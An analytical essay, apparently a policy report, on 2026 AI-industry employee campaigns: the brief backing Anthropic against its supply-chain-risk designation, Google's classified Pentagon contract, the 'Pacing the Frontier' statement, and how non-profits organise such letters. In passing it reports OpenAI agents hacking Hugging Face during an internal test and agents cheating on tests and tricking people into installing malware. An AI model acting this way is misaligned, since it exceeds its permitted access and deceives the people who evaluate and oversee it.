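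The addition was the closest the February campaign came to winning a concession. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The employees' contribution cannot be isolated, because customers were also boycotting ChatGPT and Amodei had called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

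### The brief for Anthropic

On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits over the designation. Within hours more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted an amicus brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would make the country less competitive in AI. Dean signed too, after Turner asked him to. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, put the brief together.

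This text was easier for OpenAI's staff to sign than a letter against their employer's contract, because OpenAI had itself told the government that it opposed the designation. The employees spoke only for themselves, but the next day Microsoft (2026) filed a brief as a company, asking the court to temporarily suspend the government's action.

The courts have since disagreed. In late August a federal judge in Northern California, where the employees had filed their brief, ruled that the designation was illegal and amounted to "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. AI engineers can speak with some authority about that threat, but they had no special knowledge of the government's motives, which are central to a finding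 of retaliation. Anthropic could also supply technical evidence itself. The employees' brief may have helped, but it probably did not decide the case.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems despite the California ruling.

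The Washington decision could make it harder for staff elsewhere to win binding limits. These staff want their companies to keep some control over how the military uses a model, and the majority accepted that such control can be a security risk. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

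### Google signs on the day of the letter

Google took two months longer than OpenAI to reach a deal. Turner used the time to write a 25-page counter-proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use. He says experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. Turner also says senior managers had insisted Google would not sign, but The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that the talks were moving towards "all lawful uses".

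On 27 April more than 580 Google employees sent a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The number of signatories soon passed 600. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, as well as senior DeepMind researchers. Two-thirds agreed to be named, and the rest asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

The signers asked Google to refuse all classified work, which went much further than the two limits in February. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google could not see what the military asked its models or how it used the answers. Even with a good contract, the company would have to rely on the Pentagon's word. The signers wrote that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Quartz (2026) notes that their concerns extended beyond weapons and surveillance. Sofia Liguori, a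 DeepMind engineer in Britain who signed, told Bloomberg that managers had mainly answered such concerns by asking staff to trust them to sign good contracts.

This reasoning holds if nobody from the company can monitor classified use. OpenAI's arrangement suggests a possible compromise in which staff with security clearance watch for violations. But they could not tell their colleagues what they saw, so most employees would still have to rely on trust.

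Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. on Monday, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The first report of the letter, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), had appeared at 12:10 p.m. Washington time that day (9:10 a.m. in California). Google therefore signed a little under four hours after that report if the source meant Washington time, or a little under seven if the source meant California time. Some reports put the contract a day after the letter, perhaps because news of the deal came out on Tuesday.

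The letter is very unlikely to have influenced terms that the two sides had been negotiating for weeks. The dates also show that Google did not consider the request overnight and then reject it. But managers had been hearing the staff's objections since February, so they knew about them when they signed the agreement.

The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* gives the terms as The Information reported them. The table compares them with Anthropic's position and OpenAI's amended contract.

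| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes, with stated limits | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance | No deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data | Model "not intended" for mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | Model may not direct them where current rules require human control | Model "not intended" for them without appropriate human oversight |
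| Safety filters | Anthropic keeps safeguards against the two uses | OpenAI controls them | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

Under its contract, Google also has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions about operations. A Google spokesperson described the contract as an extension of an agreement from the previous November. According to the spokesperson, Google still shared the general view that domestic mass surveillance is an unacceptable use of AI, and that autonomous weapons need appropriate human oversight. In a memo, Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

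Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argues that the safety clauses do not bind the Pentagon, because saying that a model "is not intended for, and should not be used for" something discourages that use without making it a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, adds that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike. If they are right, Google's contract is consistent with its stated position only as long as the Pentagon chooses to respect the limits.

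Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of it and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes an anonymous DeepMind researcher who accepted that current models are too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher worried that the precedent would make it hard for Google to tighten the terms once more capable models arrived.

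### What had changed since 2018

The Maven letter drew a far larger share of Google's staff than the April 2026 letter, whose first 600 signers were about 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's workforce. The DeepMind researcher said that the new letter had around a thousand signatures by early May, and that many colleagues had not heard of the contract because Google had never clearly announced it. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Fortune that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry.

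Competitors were also more willing to do the work. Other companies took over Maven after Google left, but in 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms for classified use. Google's staff could no longer expect the company's refusal to keep the technology from the Pentagon. They could still ask Google not to take part on grounds of conscience or reputation, but that argument is weaker with a manager who expects a competitor to get the money.

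Refusing had become riskier for the company too. In 2018 Google gave up a contract and some goodwill in Washington. Anthropic lost its contracts and then had to fight a designation that threatened its sales to other firms that work for the military. Neither court had ruled on the designation when Google signed, so Google's managers had to allow for the same treatment.

Because the work was classified, staff also lost their usual way of finding out what to oppose. Reporters had exposed Maven, but the engineers who built Gemini, Google's main AI model, might never learn of a comparable use of it. They therefore could not judge whether the Pentagon was staying within the contract's limits.

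Google had also dropped its 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance, so the signers could not argue that the contract broke company rules. They had to ask for new rules. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind staff seeking union recognition asked Google in May to restore the promise.

The April signers were unusually senior, but they did not threaten to leave as a group. Turner had hoped Dean might use the possibility of leaving to stop the deal, but does not believe Dean did so. Turner resigned after Google signed the contract. Dean had also left by early August, though Turner notes that no public information connects Dean's departure with the contract.

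## The Pacing the Frontier statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, three months after Google signed its Pentagon contract despite its employees' objections. Staff of rival AI companies again signed a text together, this time with many senior managers. A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test.

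### What the signers asked for

The statement is about 150 words long. It opens with the claim that AI could make the future much better but might not, which hardly anyone in the industry would dispute. Its main warning is about the automation of AI research, which the leading companies believe they could be close to achieving. AI systems would then do much of the work of designing and training their successors, a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. The signers find it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems.

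Some signers added comments about what they had seen at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining of the base models behind Claude at Anthropic, wrote that models were taking over more of the job every month, including the design and analysis of experiments. Alex Cloud, a colleague, had written code by hand a year earlier and now gave Claude high-level instructions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Anthropic had disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code. Outsiders can't check the signers' remarks, and a model can write most of the code without doing most of the research. Still, these employees would be among the first to notice models taking over their work.

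The signers say that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, but that competition discourages every company and every country from slowing down alone. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

The signers say the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development across companies and may include slowing it. They don't define these tools, but some of the comments suggest what they could be. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted companies to disclose more about their training runs and the models they use internally, and wanted countries to be able to verify each other's commitments. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI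 research at Meta, asked for limits based on measured risk and warned against arbitrary thresholds.

The statement's only request is in its last sentence, where the signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". The Trump administration had in fact spent the previous two months restricting new models, with few rules or explanations. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the signers mentioned this work to present their request to the White House as a continuation of its own policy.

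The signers did not ask anyone to slow down in July 2026. They made no demands of their employers, set no level of danger at which pacing should begin, and did not threaten to stop work. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed while believing the current pace was not yet dangerous. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan they did not want a pause. The government could start to meet the request by paying for research and opening talks with other countries, which would not require a new law or treaty.

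### Who signed

The list had 1,273 names on 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). About six in seven of the 1,324 had signed by the end of the first day. Bloomberg had already reported that the text was circulating, so the organisers evidently collected most of the names before publication. They had help from the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Early signers therefore never had to appear on a short list, the same protection that Cashman's conditional signatures are meant to give.

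The table combines a copy of the list from 28 July with Andrew Trask's estimates of participation, which Mowshowitz reproduces. The company responses come from Mowshowitz and from a CNN report carried by ABC7 San Francisco, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Estimated share of staff | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
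| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8 per cent | Endorsed the statement |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3 per cent | Endorsed the statement |
| Google | 191 | 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind | No immediate reply to CNN |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Declined to comment |

The other 18 signers worked elsewhere, at companies such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Mistral.

The percentages are rough. Trask searched the website for each company's name on the evening of 28 July, found slightly more signers than the table shows, and divided the totals by LinkedIn headcounts of 5,567 for Anthropic, 10,473 for OpenAI and 10,219 for Google DeepMind. The Google estimate is the least reliable. It counts everyone who gave Google as their employer, including a security officer at Google Cloud, against the headcount of DeepMind alone, which overstates the share. But LinkedIn's headcount is more than twice the roughly 4,000 people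 DeepMind employed in 2024, and if it includes people who don't work there, it understates the share.

The share of OpenAI staff who signed was clearly higher than the 2 per cent or less who had backed SB 1047 in 2024. Google's staff were less responsive than in February, when about 800 signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, perhaps because that letter concerned military use of AI, which had troubled them since Project Maven. The organisers of the July statement may also have made less effort to reach Google staff outside DeepMind.

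The signers were unusually senior. They included Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Mowshowitz notes that about 4 per cent of all staff at the three companies signed, but a far higher share of the best-known people did. Amodei is the only chief executive among the 20 names at the top of the list. Mowshowitz also found the absence of Elon Musk's company xAI, by then part of SpaceX, conspicuous.

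Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, even though the two companies that employed most signers supported the text. They may have worried about future employers or abuse from strangers. One anonymous signer at Anthropic wrote that many politicians still suspected the companies of exaggerating for marketing, while people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance beyond their control in two years or in four.

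### Pressure on managers who agree

On 29 July, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios. OpenAI said AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic had gone further on 4 June, when it called for a coordinated way to pause. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a joint slowdown in case models began building their own successors. Anthropic employees who signed the statement were therefore supporting something close to company policy.

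A reader of Mowshowitz's blog argued that employ    letters work when they pressure managers, as the letter to reinstate Altman did, and that this statement was really an attempt to change US government policy. The argument is broadly right for Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies endorsed the statement, which also made their employees' signatures less informative.

Signing meant more at Meta because its 62 signers were taking a public position closer to its competitors' than to that of their own chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On the day Zhao signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He also said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). Meta had not opposed the statement.

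Employees can also quote an endorsement later. Managers who have said publicly that the world may need to pace AI will find it harder to tell their staff that slowing down is unthinkable. Some signers already wanted their companies to act. John Schulman hoped that AI companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, and Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a dangerous race.

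But the statement contains little that these employees could hold managers to. A company can endorse every word and still train its next model on schedule, and if no international effort appears, it can blame the US government. Polaroid's staff had a promise about particular customers, and a delivery note could show that the company had broken it. The statement is mild partly because it had managers' support. OpenAI helped to word it, so it was unlikely to include a demand on OpenAI. But that support also made it harder for officials to dismiss the request as a quarrel between staff and employers.

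### Too soft, too self-interested or too optimistic

Supporters of the statement valued its breadth most. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement across such bitter rivals was a warning worth heeding. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped that coordination would become possible once people at the various companies, and in China and the United States, saw that the others also wanted to slow down. The list was much weaker evidence of this wish across countries than across companies, because 1,116 of the first 1,134 signers worked for four American companies.

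Mowshowitz attributes the statement's broad support to careful drafting. The signers distinguished preparing to slow down from slowing down, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and avoided spelling out the worst dangers. This allowed people to sign even if they thought it was far too early to slow down.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, disliked this caution. In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, Soares went through the text clause by clause and judged it decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by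 praising the better commute.

Soares also thought that the phrase "emerging risks" let readers imagine today's hacking incidents, while many signers had human extinction in mind. Soares expected security measures and oversight to be useless against machines that were rapidly improving themselves, even though these measures sounded reassuring. Soares thought the sentence should have said that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Still, Soares approved of the warning about automated research and was glad the statement existed.

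Mowshowitz preferred that sentence too but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. Mild wording attracts more signers, which suits a statement meant to show how many insiders want to prepare, but it hides how frightened some of them are. In the comments, one signer, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic, called the industry's project "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Another, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development.

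Other signers worried about pacing itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a researched plan to an improvised one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the pacing tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that many slowdown proposals would concentrate control of AI. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced systems into private use, beyond independent scrutiny. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead.

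These signers agreed that someone should prepare for a decision about speed, but they might well disagree about the decision itself. The comments don't show how opinion divided across the whole list, because only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left one, and those 70 may not be typical.

The Next Web reported three objections from critics outside the companies. One came from the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signers had anticipated this by asking for an international effort, but they gave no reason to expect China to join.

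Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the company leaders on the list that they "could just stop". Companies can do so for short periods. Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and the company survived. But the signers were asking for help with a lasting slowdown, which would set a company back much more than a pause of a few weeks after an accident if its rivals did not slow down too.

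The third objection was that large companies want rules that keep competitors out. Four days before the statement, Microsoft and others published an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Willison reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Pacing would be harder to enforce if anyone could build on a downloaded model close to the frontier, so companies that sell access to closed models may have a commercial reason to support pacing. But limiting the pace of frontier development would hold back the leading companies first and give everyone else time to catch up.

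Other critics doubted that the statement could change policy in Washington. The reader who thought letters should press managers also pointed out that the US government did not want to cede control of a key military technology to international bodies, and compared the signers to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and were ignored. A second reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied in effect that such letters do give politicians cover to act. The comparison with the physicists fits 1945 better than 1946, when scientists helped defeat a bill in Congress. In July 2026 the signers had no particular bill to support or oppose, although Congressman Ted Lieu soon linked their statement to his proposal for an AI "kill switch".

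### From the state legislators to the chief executives

On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on every frontier company to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, which the employees had not asked the companies to do. The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify that they kept to it. The five state legislators behind the statement had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, and they included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

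The employees had turned to the government because no company could act alone, whereas the legislators turned to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. The legislators did not want the framework to replace legislation. Like the employees, they wrote of initiatives to "pace the frontier", but they did not mention the employees' statement. Their stated reasons were reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

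About a week later Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* quotes his warning that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already". In Hirschman's terms, Coxon tried voice by signing the statement and then exit by resigning. Members of Congress were soon urging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI.

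On 12 September Amodei published an essay that went well beyond the text he had signed in July. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments.
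2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed the essay, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

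The chief executives adopted the employees' slogan within seven weeks, but the statement may not have been what persuaded them. Amodei attributes his change of mind to the Hugging Face incident and to the speed at which AI had advanced since the summer, largely because AI was helping to build AI. His essay links to the July statement only when it uses the phrase "pacing the frontier". Even the phrase may have started with management, because Nolan reports that Anthropic had already argued in its June research that the world lacked tools to pace this acceleration deliberately. Altman had also said in a podcast, released on the day of the statement, that the industry might have to pace AI development.

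xAI and Meta fit the pattern least. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed in July, yet about an hour after the essay appeared Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Meta's chief scientist and at least 61 of its other employees had signed, but Zuckerberg was not among the chief executives who came out for pacing that day. Employees' signatures were evidently neither necessary nor sufficient to win a chief executive's support. They could still have helped at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where managers now knew that many of their senior researchers would welcome the change. Two companies are too few to show whether the signatures helped, and Coxon's resignation, the unpopularity of data centres and an election 51 days away also added to the pressure to support pacing.

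### The response from Washington and Beijing

The federal government was slower to act. ABC News listed pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to pacing, along with the profit motive and competition at home and abroad. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Johnson opposed a moratorium and said the companies were responsible for making their products safe. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, everyone would know they had been seeking favourable regulation or playing election politics.

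Congress had several proposals before it, including one from Senator Bernie Sanders to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, which was far more than the July signers had requested. Another bill, according to Saunders, would have given the companies the antitrust relief they wanted. Sanders's ban had not become law by December, and at the end of November Amodei was still outlining what a federal law might contain. Parekh (2026) notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which may improve the prospects for such a law.

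The Washington Examiner reported that in October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence also recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. He applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

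The hotline is the closest thing so far to the international effort that the employees requested. It could help with pacing, because governments that slow down together need a reliable way to tell each other what has gone wrong. But it does not measure or limit the speed of AI development. It also came out of a state visit with a much wider agenda, and Amodei does not credit the employees for it.

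China's public response to the calls for pacing was hostile. According to White, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused American organisations of "fearmongering". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called pacing a "Cold War tactic". Yet at about the same time, China's minister of state security warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks. Beijing may therefore be more willing to discuss specific dangers than a general limit on the speed of AI development.

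### Two weeks' delay

The companies had begun to act by the end of November. Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had announced agreements with four organisations. On 30 November Amodei added a modest limit on speed. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

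Critics found 14 days absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because Anthropic can continue the same research with its older models while it waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers Anthropic's plans a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

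The waiting period is short, but it is more specific than anything in the July statement, and an outsider with enough access could check it. Anthropic chose it on its own and calls it an experiment.

OpenAI and Anthropic now share data on how fast their models are improving, but they disagree about how to measure that speed and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). The employees had wanted governments to help develop an accepted measure of speed, among other technical tools.

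On 8 December Senator Josh Becker introduced a pacing bill in California, SB 27. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two mechanisms that would start in April 2027. The first would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research. The second would make them wait for a set period after changing a model before using it to automate that research. The bill would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained at least one very large model. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised a co-sponsor of the bill, think it could meaningfully slow AI development. If the bill passes, the companies will face a legal limit on automated AI research. Their employees' July statement did not go as far as asking for one.

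## What non-profit organisers do

Someone has to write a joint employee statement, find people willing to sign it and keep their names confidential until publication. Employees sometimes do this themselves, as Alex Turner did at Google. This is much harder across rival companies, because their staff share no chat channels and may look disloyal if they plan a campaign with a competitor's employees. For *Pacing the Frontier*, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, did at least part of this work.

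### From draft to launch

Organisers can test a draft on a few likely signatories and a few people with doubts, noting which phrases put them off. Leo Szilard toned down his petition in 1945 after colleagues objected to the first version. Employers may also influence the wording. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the July statement's language, and Nate Soares was sure that "everyone's communications teams fought hard" over it. Mowshowitz would have preferred "potential upside" to "potential" in the phrase about realising AI's potential, and remarks that people fight over such wording behind the scenes.

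Organisers also decide what to leave out. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, pointed out that the July signers did not specify what form an intervention should take or offer evidence that would convince legislators. Mowshowitz thinks trying to do so would have been a serious mistake. Every extra detail gives somebody a reason not to sign, and the best evidence may be confidential. But someone has to supply the detail later, in meetings with officials.

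Approaching senior people first makes sense once the text is nearly final, because their names reassure everyone else. Mowshowitz infers from the July list that its organisers concentrated on them. The order of names on the *Pacing the Frontier* list on 28 July also made support look more evenly spread across the companies than it was, at least to anyone who read only the top. Anthropic's staff were 47 per cent of all signers but only 29 of the first 100, while Meta's were under 6 per cent of all signers and 11 of the first 100.

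Organisers have to collect most of the signatures in confidence. An outside organiser can keep the form off company systems, where managers might see who opened it, and can hold the names back until enough people have signed, as with conditional signatures. The text is harder to keep secret than the names, because a draft sent to more than a thousand people will probably reach a reporter, as happened in July.

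The organisers then have to check that the signers work where they say they do, and publish the list. The July website carried signers' comments under a notice that they were personal and did not necessarily represent any company's views, which let people write frankly without forcing their employers to disown the comments. Recruiting can continue after the launch. Notebookcheck names Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, as signers of the July statement, but neither was among the senior names at the top of the list on the first day.

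Someone also has to answer reporters' questions and visit legislators' offices, often for months, while the signers are back at work. Before anyone signs, lawyers can check whether the draft reveals confidential information or whether signing might breach a contract. A court brief requires lawyers, and employees have relied on Lawrence Lessig for one and the non-profit Protect Democracy for another.

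### Guidelight and Encode

Two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, founded Guidelight in May 2026, two months before the July statement. Both had already campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring. Adler was one of the former employees who tried to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and Hedley led the Not For Private Gain campaign. The MATS researcher profile *Joseph Kwon (Joe)* describes Guidelight's work as standards and assessments for safe frontier AI development. The July signers asked for "technical and governance tools", so Guidelight was helping to gather support for work similar to its own.

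Encode is older and more political. Sneha Revanur founded it in July 2020, while still in high school. It campaigned for California's SB 53 and for the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, and helped defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. It also worked on federal restrictions on the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems. Its California policy director, Seve Christian, was previously the lead legislative staffer for SB 53, and so probably knows better than most engineers at AI companies how to get a request to a legislator.

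Encode had also filed a court brief supporting a halt to OpenAI's restructuring. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode in the Musk case and asked about its funding, and Encode denied that Musk was paying for its work. Less than a year later OpenAI endorsed a statement that Encode had helped to organise. The company evidently judged the text separately from its organisers, perhaps because so many of its own senior staff had signed.

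It is unclear how the two groups divided the work. The Decoder reports that they "helped organize" the statement, while Notebookcheck says they organised it. The first version leaves open the possibility that employees started the project and then looked for help. The Decoder does not say who wrote the first draft, who recruited the senior signers or who held the list.

Their funding is also hard to trace. Encode's staff page describes its employees' careers and campaigns but does not mention donors. American charities have to make their annual tax returns public, but most can withhold donors' names. An organisation founded in May 2026 would not normally have filed a return by December. Some foundations publish their grants, which can reveal part of the funding. Until the groups publish their donors, an employee who wants to know who is paying for a campaign will have to ask before signing.

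### Checking signatures and hiding names

The organisers of *We Will Not Be Divided*, the February 2026 letter on military use of AI, asked people to use a work email address or company badge to prove that they worked at Google or OpenAI. The organisers promised to delete the data within 24 hours.

Each kind of proof of employment has a weakness. Someone who can receive a message at a company address almost certainly has an account there, but the company may be able to see the message in its mail system. A photograph of a badge avoids that system, but it is easier to forge and gives the organiser the signatory's name and often their face.

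Deleting the data limits the harm if someone later hacks the organisers or a court orders them to hand over their files. But then nobody can audit the list afterwards, and the organisers may not notice if a person signs twice. To catch repeats, they could keep a scrambled version of each email address, called a hash. However, a company knows all its employees' addresses, so if it obtained the hashes and knew the method, it could hash every address and look for matches. Using a secret key in the hashing would prevent this, as long as the organisers kept the key safe.

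*Pacing the Frontier* listed 867 named and 267 anonymous signers at launch. The anonymous entries give only an employer, such as "Anonymous — Google". Some of the named signers are also hard to trace. A few gave a single name, and one appears as Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee with a large online following. According to a post that Mowshowitz reprints, Roon signed with a real name, but the organisers "decided it's cooler" to print the pseudonym.

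Readers can look up most of the named signers and check whether they work where the list says. A well-known scientist listed without having signed would probably say so. Readers can also see how broadly the organisers used the word "employees", since the list includes Ben Buchanan, a consultant to Anthropic, and Wojciech Zaremba, who gave his employer as the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI.

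Readers cannot check an anonymous entry themselves, so they have to trust that the organisers did. They can't tell whether the signatory is a research director or a new recruit, or whether two entries belong to the same person.

How much it matters whether anonymous signatures are genuine depends on what someone wants to prove with the list. Even if every anonymous signature on the July statement were false, 867 named people, including the chief scientists of several companies, would still have signed it, so the case for broad concern would hardly change. *We Will Not Be Divided* depended more on trust, since about half of its early signers withheld their names. *A Right to Warn* depended on trust even more, because readers could not confirm that any current OpenAI employee had signed.

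An organiser could let a law firm or a reporter inspect a sample of the evidence before deleting it. That would give readers some independent assurance, but signers would have to trust one more person with their names.

### Letters without an institution, and institutions without employees

The organisers of *We Will Not Be Divided* said they had no affiliation, which made it difficult to dismiss the letter as the project of a company or a donor. It drew hundreds of signatures within days, so a campaign across rival companies can evidently gather support without an established non-profit. It had some advantages that other campaigns may lack, because only two companies were involved, the demand was narrow, and the Pentagon's deadline gave everyone a reason to act at once. Without an institution, there may later be no staff to follow up the request and nobody with a reputation to lose if the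 names leak.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, has mainly sought signatures from scientists and public figures. Its 2023 statement, a single 22-word sentence, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* explains that the statement was meant to establish a consensus about the risks, and contrasts it with an earlier letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, that called for a pause in AI training.

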